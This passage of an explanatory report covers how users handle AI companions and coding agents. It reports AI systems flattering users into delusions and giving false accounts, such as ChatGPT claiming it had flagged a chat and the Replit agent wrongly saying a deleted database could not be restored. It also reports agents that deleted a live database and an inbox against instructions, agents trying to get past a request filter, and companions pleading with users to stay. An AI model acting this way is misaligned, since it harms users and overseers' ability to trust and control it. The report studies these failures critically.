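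Saved conversations probably preserve more than a description does, because they give the new model examples to imitate. A companion's account of its own style is just more generated text, and it may mention warmth and humour but leave out the odd punctuation that made the replies recognisable. Long transcripts, however, may not fit into the context, in which case the product uses only parts of them.

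When OpenAI retires a model, a custom GPT built on it keeps its instructions but loses the model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from custom GPTs and ordinary chats on the same day in March 2026.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its developer interface, so some people could return to it. But Wu found that OpenAI had removed the later version from the interface on 17 February 2026. The most recent version left was from November 2024, so someone who went back might get an older GPT-4o than the one they had known.

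Users can be sure of keeping a model only if they have a copy of its weights. About 1.3% of the posts in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI mentioned local or open-source models, which people can download and run on their own computers. An update can change such a companion only if the owner installs the update. Users could not download GPT-4o because OpenAI had not released its weights.

Reports of success vary. One member credited a daily ritual of sharing a cup of tea for the fact that "we never lost each other" in the move to GPT-5. Another was grieving because the companions were "nothing like themselves" on the new model. Both may be right about their own experience, since one person may care most about shared memories and another about tone. The ritual affects the model only by adding words about tea to the context, but it may comfort the person who drinks the tea, as ritual comforted the islanders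 Malinowski studied when they were on the open sea.

Members also try to train their companions. One guide advises praising replies that sound right and objecting to those that don't: "Do it enough, and it learns." This can work well within a conversation, and the effect can carry over to later chats if the product stores the preference as a memory. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so clearing the chat and the stored memories would undo the training.

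### Correcting a companion's hurtful remarks

Users face similar limits when they try to change what a companion says. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024) studied people whose companions had made discriminatory remarks. They collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms, 48 of them about misogyny and 30 about bias against LGBTQ+ people. They then interviewed 20 experienced users from six countries and watched them try to correct a biased companion.

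The interviewees explained the remarks with three folk theories, and most held more than one:

- All 20 sometimes saw the companion as a baby that learns from the people around it, so that bad users can corrupt it.
- Seventeen saw it as a machine that repeats the biases in its training data or its design.
- Eleven saw it as a "cosplayer", an actor whose prejudices belong to the role.

The machine and cosplayer theories are largely right, and they describe different causes. A model learns stereotypes from its training text, and a character description such as "domineering CEO" makes some of them more likely to appear. The baby theory is right that a companion adapts to its user during a conversation, but mostly wrong that strangers can corrupt it. Their chats could affect another user's companion only if the company trained a later model on them.

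The users had seven strategies. They deleted or replaced the remark, gave it a low rating, reasoned with the companion, persuaded it gently, got angry, edited the character's description, or stepped outside the story with a note marked "OOC", for "out of character". Fan and colleagues recorded how well users thought these worked but did not measure the results. How long each correction can last follows from what it changes:

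| Correction | What it changes | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a new reply | One reply | Until something similar prompts another such remark |
| Going back and deleting | The remark and everything after it leave the context | The remark stays gone, but its cause may remain |
| Rewriting the reply | The context now contains a better example | As long as the example stays in the context |
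| Reasoning, persuasion, anger or an OOC note | The conversation | As long as the text stays in the context, or longer if the product stores it as a memory |
| Editing the character's description | Text that the model receives with every reply | Until someone edits it again, though a new model may follow it differently |
| Giving a low rating | Nothing in the current chat | Possibly permanent, if the company uses ratings to train a later model |

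The interviewees' experience mostly fits this. Several found that deleting a remark helped only for a while. One reported that adding respect for women to a character's description made discriminatory remarks less likely, though another pointed out that the companion could still pick them up from earlier conversations. An out-of-character (OOC) note usually got a quick apology, but the character's prejudices came back.

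One woman's experience shows especially clearly that corrections are stored in the conversation. She estimated that at first the character's introduction determined about 80% of her companion's personality and her own messages 20%. After many gentle conversations the proportions had reversed, and the companion rarely said anything hurtful. But when she talked to the same character from a new account, the discriminatory remarks returned. Her percentages are guesses, but her theory is a good one, because her messages had come to fill most of the context and the new account started without them.

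Users generally thought that the effects of patient teaching lasted longest. One praised AI for yielding to an argument until it "fully agrees with my perspective". Sycophancy could produce the same agreement, so the agreement does not show that the companion would treat other users better, or even the same user once the argument has left the context. Teaching can also be exhausting, as it was for one person who argued with a companion for several hours and called it a male chauvinist without changing its attitude. Such an argument also fills the context with the subject the user wants to get rid of.

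The more effective corrections can be hard for users to accept. Going back to an earlier point in the conversation deletes everything said since, and one woman asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget months together over one infuriating remark. Editing the companion's description is easier to justify if she thinks of the companion as an actor rather than a person.

### Limits on the companion and on oneself

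Other people try to limit how a companion behaves or how much they use it. *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationships with AI. Technical problems were the most common subject (31%), followed by the companies' rules and filters (26%), unwanted behaviour by the companion (20%) and effects on the user's life (17%). Only 6% of the posts were mainly about happy intimacy.

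Each year, the odds that a post was about company rules rose by 36%, while the odds that it was about intimacy fell by 30%. Users may have learned how much their relationships depend on a company. But the mix of forums also changed, from r/replika alone in 2017 to 15 forums in 2024, and 91% of users posted only once. The trend may therefore partly reflect different people posting rather than people changing their minds.

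Some of these users wanted to cut down. One asked how to stop using Character.AI to cope, and others described compulsive use. Even those who thought leaving might be good for their mental health were generally reluctant to delete their companions. In less than 1% of posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, users expressed an intention to use AI companions less or quit, compared with 26% in which they planned to continue.

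Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for similar accounts by teenagers. They extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by people aged 13 to 17. Nobody verified the ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, the classifier was right about 91% of the time but missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.

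The researchers sorted the material into seven themes, none of which is about limits that users successfully set for themselves. The largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers the harms of dependence, such as guilt, poor concentration at school and loss of control. One person kept choosing the chatbot over studying for upcoming exams. Another used it almost every day and neglected sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

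Limits on the chatbot's behaviour often failed too. One user told a character that they were underage, and it kept making sexual advances. Another set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Some users edited the chatbot's messages to restore the role they had asked for. As with Fan's interviewees, editing changes the text the model continues from, so it may work better than an objection, which may not change the model's replies.

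Some chatbots also make it harder for users to limit their own use. One user found that a character acted upset whenever they said they would be away for a while. If someone has decided to stop at ten o'clock and their companion pleads with them to stay, keeping to that limit can feel like hurting a friend.

Several users wanted companies to set limits for teenagers, including a ban on sexual content, but objected to losing access altogether. One had used an app to manage their mental health but lost access because they were a minor. Another stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan to verify their age, because they feared being hacked or identified.

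### Reminders that the companion is not human

People disagree about whether a companion should regularly remind its user that it is not human. A reminder could help someone who loses track of what is real. In the study of teenagers, one person sometimes could not tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a language model labelled 4.6% of posts as showing some confusion about reality.

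Some users seek out reminders that their companion is software. One member of the forum regularly asked a companion called Wren about the code and probabilities behind its replies, and wrote that "the transparency keeps me grounded". The member added that these talks had also strengthened their feelings for Wren.

The main objection to reminding users that a companion is artificial is that most of them already know. Namvarpour and colleagues found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. One person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real.

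A reminder can also hurt users. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI could not stop crying after an AI husband of ten months rejected a declaration of love for the first time. Another reported that GPT-5 had said it was not the same being as the earlier companion and would not pretend to be. Both messages came from the companion itself during an intimate conversation. Such badly timed messages can be very distressing, but a notice at the edge of the screen might have a much milder effect.

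A reminder can be useful even when it causes distress. One user already felt ashamed and empty about the relationship, and whenever the text broke down, it reminded the user that the companion had no real feelings and "everything felt cheap". That moment may help someone who wants to leave, but it could come at a dangerous time for someone who turns to a companion to avoid self-harm, as another member did.

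How users feel during a chat may also be a poor guide to whether they need an interruption. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 experienced users talked to role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week. Those who began with problems such as depression, loneliness or anxiety felt some relief while using the companions. Afterwards their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms got worse. All the participants used companions, so the study cannot show that the companions caused the decline. Deng and colleagues recommend safeguards that respond to a user's changing state, which a reminder on a fixed timer does not do.

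These studies did not test reminders directly. To find out whether reminders help, researchers would have to show them to a randomly chosen group of users, follow all participants for several weeks, and measure distress and contact with other people as well as hours of use. They would also need to test different kinds of reminder, since a notice from the company, an honest answer to a question and a companion that suddenly drops its role may have very different effects.

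Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions be honest about not being human and never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. The second recommendation may matter more, because a notice every few hours that the companion is a program will do little for a user if the companion then begs them not to go.

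## How users try to break out of delusional conversations

Some people talk with a chatbot for weeks and come to believe that they have made a great discovery, or that the chatbot has become conscious. The press calls this "AI psychosis". *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term "AI-associated delusions", because most known cases lack the hallucinations and disordered thought typical of psychotic illness. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be more than half a million people, but many of them might have been ill anyway. According to *You’re Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), it is unclear how often chatbots bring on a new psychosis and how often they worsen an existing one.

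People in these conversations often suspect that something is wrong, and many of them ask the chatbot.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking with ChatGPT. The New York Times published an analysis of his transcript that August, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks began by asking about pi after watching a video with his son. When he remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within days he believed that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments.

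Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Around midnight on the first day, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it answered "not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. A week later he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-play that existed only inside their conversation. This was almost exactly what was happening, but ChatGPT talked him out of the idea, replying, "You're deep in the woods of something real" (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

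Brooks also looked for outside opinions. Several friends found the theory exciting, and one was drawn into the delusion with him. His brother told him to snap out of it, and ChatGPT wrote him a list of reasons he did not have delusions of grandeur. Brooks contacted security agencies and dozens of researchers, almost none of whom replied. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious.

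Brooks consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. He took some comfort from this. On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he copied each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT replied that it had made the story up.

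Even then, ChatGPT's account of itself was unreliable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full transcript. Fortune's *Ex-OpenAI researcher shows how ChatGPT can push users into delusion* reports that he found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI.

### Why asking ChatGPT did not help

Each time Brooks asked for a reality check, the chatbot's context was already full of excitement about his theory. After days of praise, the most probable reply was more praise. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvisational actors who keep adding to a scene. A chatbot that behaves this way was unlikely to tell Brooks to get some sleep, because that would have interrupted the scene.

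The Times gave parts of the conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, even though each received fewer than 20 earlier messages. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat. The test was small, but it suggests that Gemini helped Brooks mainly because it hadn't seen the old conversation. His two Gemini checks suggest that the wording mattered too.

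Asking repeatedly can also strengthen a false belief. If a chatbot says yes 98% of the time whether or not a theory is true, a yes is not evidence for the theory. But suppose a user thinks each yes is 10% more likely if the theory is true, and treats the answers as independent. Fifty yeses would then multiply the user's odds for the theory by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A user who first gave the theory a one in a thousand chance of being true would now give it about one in ten.

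### Chat logs from other users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people with such experiences. A language model labelled all 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

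The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they told users their ideas had grand significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed feelings or sentience. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for a long time may be more likely to send them.

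Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the users died by suicide.

These logs can't show how common such conversations are or whether chatbots cause the delusions. The participants volunteered, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much and stayed well, and no diagnoses for most participants. GPT-4o was the chatbot in 81% of the conversations, so the results may not apply to other models. The automatic labels matched the majority human label 78% of the time.

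### Experiments with long conversations

Long conversations can make a model less accurate. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study that gave 18 commercial models between 10,000 and 500,000 tokens of text. None could reliably find information across the full length it was supposed to handle.

However, length alone does not seem to make models much more sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation reduced inappropriate agreement with the user by 1.45 percentage points on average. *Prompt Design at Scale* cites a study by Prasad, with 80,433 trials on six models, which found that whether earlier messages leaned towards agreement or correction had a much larger effect than the number of messages.

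Nicholls and colleagues tested how delusional messages earlier in a conversation affect a chatbot's later replies. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation with GPT-5. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116. After each version, Lee sent the same 12 messages, on topics such as stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Human raters scored the replies for risky behaviour from 0 to 3.

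GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. But GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 intervened more when given some of the history. Both models treated Lee's earlier messages as signs that he was ill. Claude often apologised for its part in the delusion before urging him to get help, although GPT-5 had written the earlier replies.

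Lee also asked, with the full history, whether he was unwell, as Brooks had. GPT-4o assured him that "the glitches are real". Gemini treated the simulation as meaningful but advised him to go on living normally.

Nicholls and colleagues used only one invented conversation and usually collected one reply to each message. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the real logs of 18 users and had newer models write the next reply. Adding the 350 messages that came before an excerpt raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after controlling for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

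*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and Varadarajan, 2026) compared simulated users who were distressed and delusional with users who were only distressed. Six models detected distress about equally often in both groups, but they took steps to protect the delusional users up to 4.5 times less often. They failed most often when they had affirmed more of the user's premises, but sympathy for the user's feelings did not have this effect. This may explain why a chatbot can tell someone to eat and rest while agreeing that spies are watching the house.

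### The rules that peers share

Brooks now belongs to a support group for people who have had similar episodes. On LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI, users have written guides for people who believe they have awakened a chatbot or made a scientific breakthrough with one. Peers advise opening a fresh chat, turning memory off, trying a different model, leaving out who wrote the idea, showing the idea to a qualified person and taking a break. Experiments support parts of the first four suggestions, while the last two rest mostly on testimony and clinical judgement.

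In the experiment with Lee, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro were much safer without the old conversation. But Grok 4.1 Fast was still unsafe in a fresh chat, scoring 1.65 for risk with no history. When Lee wrote that his reflection was a malevolent being, Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. GPT-5.2 and Claude intervened less in a fresh chat, where there was less reason for concern. However, Lee wrote as if the delusion were true even in a new chat. Someone who asks a neutral question, as Brooks finally did, may get a more sceptical answer.

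A fresh chat also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, as Tran's trivia test showed. Starting over helps when the conversation itself caused the error, provided the user doesn't carry it into the new chat. One person in the chat-log study had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new chat after another.

Memory can bring the old conversation into a new chat even if the user pastes nothing. ChatGPT became able to draw on earlier chats only months before Brooks asked about pi, and Toner warned that a fresh chat was therefore "actually not fresh". *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that giving 14 models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 to 21 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that memory profiles made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini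 more sycophantic. These experiments support turning memory off to reduce agreement, but they did not test whether doing so helps a person give up a delusion.

Delusional replies are much more common in some models than in others. In *DelusionEval*, they made up 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But users can't easily tell which model is safer, and the newer or larger model in a product family was not always better. Different models also share many errors, so agreement from a second model is weaker evidence than it seems. The Times's test suggests that switching models does little if the user carries over the old conversation.

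The experiments on wording found that leaving out who wrote an idea removes one reason for the chatbot to flatter. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) found that taking a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in multi-turn debates.

Showing the idea to a qualified person is sensible but hard to do. The experts Brooks wrote to had no reason to answer a stranger with an astonishing claim. One cryptography expert did reply and sent him puzzles to crack. This was a better check than any opinion, because the person who had encrypted the message would know whether the answer was right, while Brooks lacked the training to recognize when ChatGPT falsely claimed that its programs had broken a code.

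The advice to take a break resembles what psychiatrists know about delusions shared by two people. According to University of Michigan Health's *AI and psychosis*, these often end only when the second person gets away from the first. Nobody seems to have tested whether breaks help by assigning some chatbot users to take one and others to carry on, and an experiment that left people in a delusion would be unethical.

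Users can't count on the chatbot to suggest a break. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user who was slowly becoming psychotic. Between day 3 and day 7, the three Claude 4.5 models began advising him to step away from the chatbot, and they repeated this on most days. Both versions of GPT-5.1 treated his messages as signs of illness and offered support, but never told him to stop talking to them. GPT-4o gave the advice once, on day 28. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated his messages as signs of illness. Each model had only one conversation, so another run could have gone differently.

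### What companies have changed

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show "gentle reminders" to take breaks during long sessions. That week it also released GPT-5, which was partly meant to be less sycophantic. Anthropic told the Times that it had introduced a system to make Claude treat users' theories critically and express concern about grandiose ideas or changes of mood.

Outside researchers have better measurements of the changes to the models than of the reminders. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT in its ordinary chat window, with another model playing a user drawn to conspiracies or grand theories. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. The two suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, and GPT-5 more as the conversation went on and the user got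 worse.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. When the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, the model responded warmly and kept chatting. The conversations lasted only 20 turns and used temporary chats, so they could not test the effects of memory or weeks of use.

Later models did better, though progress was uneven. GPT-5 wrote the replies that drew Lee deeper into his delusion in September 2025. Three months later, GPT-5.2 resisted the same conversation. In *DelusionEval*, the share of delusional replies rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The researchers caution that a good score does not mean a model is clinically safe.

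Aquilina and colleagues found that instructing models to assess the user's distress made them respond worse to delusional users. The gap closed when the instructions described delusions and explained how to respond to them, but this approach depended on software to detect the delusion, and that software was unreliable with the most vulnerable models. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language grew much less over a conversation when the chatbot adjusted its replies to a running score of how delusional the user's language was.

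OpenAI has reported success with its own changes, but Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. The chat-log study recommends that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations with independent researchers. Borderline cases would be especially useful because researchers could compare people who became deluded with people who had similar conversations and did not.

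## Written safety rules for AI agents

Unlike a chatbot that only writes, an agent can delete files, send email or change a live website, so many people give their agents written rules, such as "never delete anything" or "ask me first". Some type the rules into the chat. Programmers often put them in an instruction file, a text file that the agent's software adds to the context at the start of every session. The two most common are AGENTS.md, which works with many agents, and CLAUDE.md, made for Anthropic's Claude Code.

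### What people write

In October 2026, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 26% had at least one of two kinds of instruction file for coding agents, with a median of 818 words of instructions. Of the projects with instructions, 98% included a rule and 78% prohibited something. Three quarters of the instructions gave no reason, and only 11% of the projects cited an incident or other evidence.

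Most of the rules are about doing the work well, such as following a code style or running the tests. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files. Zarzycki's estimate is about 28%, though the two samples differ. Security's share of individual instructions is much smaller. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,726 explicit instructions that an agent could act on, and only 1.4% concerned security.

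Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, used a language model to identify security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. It found 870 rules across 201 projects. The largest groups were about permission and approval (290), destructive commands (248), and passwords and other secrets (140). The search missed about a third of the security rules, so the true numbers are higher.

Developers said they changed their written rules mainly to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding another prohibition, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's guide to the files that hold these rules, suggests adding a rule when Claude makes the same mistake twice. But developers rarely delete old rules, and the guide warns that Claude follows long files less reliably, so each new rule may slightly weaken all the others.

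### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

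Lemkin's rules were in an instruction file called replit.md. Hackaday (2025) reports that when he confronted the agent, it quoted one of them, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and wrote that it had broken it. The agent could therefore find the rule afterwards, but its reply doesn't show how much the rule influenced it when it ran the command that emptied the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Over the following weekend, the company began separating development databases from live ones, so an agent working on an app would have no access to live data, whatever instructions it had been given.

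### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on her own computer. It handled a small test inbox well for weeks. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox.

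Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Screenshots transcribed by Willison show her asking what was going on while the agent ran a command to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on its list to keep. She finally ran to the computer and shut the program down. This worked regardless of what the model wrote next, whereas her messages had at best added text to the model's context.

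Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary when the context is nearly full. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that the agent lost her instruction when it compressed the history. The weeks of testing could not have revealed this if the test inbox was too small to fill the context.

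### Why a rule is not a lock

The folk theory behind these rules is that writing a rule prevents an agent from breaking it. Lemkin seems to have expected this, since he asked how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". The expectation is reasonable because many other files in a software project work this way. If a settings file turns a feature off, the feature stays off. Agents also follow most people's rules often enough that the rules look binding.

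Even experts can rely too much on a rule. Yue, whose job is to keep AI systems under human control, called her error a "rookie mistake".

A written rule is only one part of an agent's context. The task, an error message or a web page the agent has just read can also affect what it does. A rule can still have a large effect. Yan cites research in which removing one sentence about the limits of an agent's task raised the share of actions outside those limits from 0% to 17.1%.

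A rule that usually works may not be good enough when one failure can destroy a database. If an agent follows a rule 99% of the time and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 occasions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Writing the rule in capital letters may make the agent more likely to comply, as threats sometimes seem to, but the rule is still text that the agent can fail to follow.

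A rule that drops out of the context has no effect. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example much like Yue's. A summary keeps the user's request to delete promotional and spam emails but omits the need for approval. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without asking. In the study's tests with constraints from real programming sessions, the summaries kept at most 28.6% of the constraints.

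*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested agents that had three rules. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In real sessions, the compaction summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

Where the user puts a rule therefore matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads a project's main CLAUDE.md file after each compaction, so a rule in that file returns to the context in full. A rule typed into the chat, as Yue's was, survives only if the summary includes it. But even a rule that stays in the context can lose influence. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that the file's layout made little difference, but that agents followed instructions less well as a session went on.

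### Permissions and backups

According to Anthropic's guide, Claude treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action, users need a permission setting or a hook, a small program that runs before the agent acts and can stop it. These controls work outside the context, so compaction cannot remove them and other text cannot outweigh them.

Yan checked how many of the written security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. By the strictest standard, the control had to cover the whole rule without also blocking many safe actions. Only 4.4% of the rules had such a control, and even the loosest standard gave about 16%. Some examples show why:

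| Written rule | Matching control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not run rails credentials" | Deny | The software can block that exact command |
| "Commit and push only when asked" | Ask | The software can request approval before the command runs |
| "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" | None | The software cannot tell whether this is a release |
| "Never commit secrets or tokens" | None | The controls do not read what is in the files |

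Most rules therefore have no ready-made control to enforce them, though programmers can build some, such as a scanner that looks for passwords in code before anyone publishes it. Developers cannot tell from a rule's wording whether it has a control. Rules with "never" had one slightly more often than rules with "do not", but the ranges overlapped. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only" channel because developers who write a security rule there get no sign of whether anything will enforce it.

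Permissions can fail too. A request for approval protects only users who read it before they click, and blocking one delete command may leave the agent other ways to delete the same file. It is often safer to limit what the agent can reach, for example by letting it read email but not delete it, or by giving it a copy of the database. A backup makes a deletion reversible, provided the agent cannot delete the backup as well, but it cannot undo an email the agent has already sent.

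### How well agents follow instruction files

Voria and colleagues measured whether agents obey the instruction files in real projects. They had a language model write a small program to test each instruction, then ran each program on the code agents produced while that instruction was in force. They could test 2,053 instructions this way.

On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the cases where it applied, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Many instructions had only one to three cases, though the pattern remained when the researchers kept only those with at least five. One researcher checked a sample of the test programs by hand and found that 71% tested the instruction correctly.

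These results are weak evidence about rules such as "ask me first", because the method examines only the finished code, and a file looks the same whether or not the agent asked before changing it. Only 18 of the tested instructions concerned security.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested one 278-word file of rules on four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. The rules worked as advice, and two of them conflicted on these tasks. One called for a particular safeguard against repeated requests, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, added the safeguard, which was meant to make the code safer but lowered its score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%.

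Dhuri also placed a filter in front of a mock online service to block forbidden requests. In 90 steps, the agents tried to get past it five times (three without the file and two with it), and the filter stopped them every time. Five attempts are too few to show whether the file made a difference.

Researchers disagree about whether instruction files help agents finish their work. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents ran for 28.6% less time when a project had an AGENTS.md file. They also cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files raised costs by about 20%. Agents in the second study solved slightly more tasks with files written by developers and slightly fewer with files written by a language model.

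Zarzycki mentions a finding by Zhang and colleagues that random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If that holds up, an agent working better after someone adds a rule is poor evidence that it is following the rule. All three studies are about how well agents complete tasks, and an agent that completes them faster could still delete the wrong database.

### Asking the agent why it did it

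When an agent breaks a rule, many people ask it for an explanation, an apology or a promise. Lemkin got an apology from his agent, but the agent still deleted the database later. According to Tom's Hardware, he had it write an apology email after a series of earlier faults, including unwanted changes and made-up data, and complained that the email itself contained lies or half-truths.

Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica explains in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) that this was wrong and that the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. The Stack reported that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed changes to the database,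 and suggested that Lemkin had believed the agent. Hackaday also reported that Replit had no way to recover the project.

Running on Replit did not give the agent knowledge of Replit's backups. To answer correctly, it would have needed the documentation in its context or a tool to check. It could more plausibly have listed the commands it had run, which may still have been in its context, and Lemkin could have checked the list against the logs.

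The reason for an action is harder to recover, because the model has no memory of it. A model is also likely to confess when accused, whatever really happened. In a test on the blog AI Weirdness, ChatGPT was told that it had once urged a company to hire a giraffe as chief executive, and it apologised, although the conversation was invented. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that such text has only the form of an apology, because a chatbot probably cannot take responsibility or feel remorse.

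A promise to do better affects an agent's later actions only while it remains in the context, unless the agent also saves it. Yue's agent apologised and added the approval rule to its memory file, so the rule could return in later sessions. But the rule was still only text and could not block the agent from acting without her approval. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke advises against forcing a model to admit its mistakes. A long confession fills the context with text about an unreliable agent, which could plausibly lead to more mistakes, but this argument is not based on test results.

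Researchers have tested whether models can report the causes of their own behaviour, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the results mixed. In some experiments, models used hints about the answer that researchers had planted in the prompt, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. People make similar errors. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the real causes.

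Other evidence is more favourable. After special training, one model could predict its own behaviour in a way that suggested it had information an outside observer lacked. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that models trained to explain themselves could track changes in their own behaviour even though the explanations they were trained on stayed the same. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) points out that without such training, a model's explanation can sound plausible and have no connection to what caused its decision.

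The user cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is accurate. Yue's diagnosis of compaction is more useful than her agent's apology because someone could test it by checking whether the summary still contained her instruction when the agent began deleting.

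## Experiments that try to correct users' beliefs

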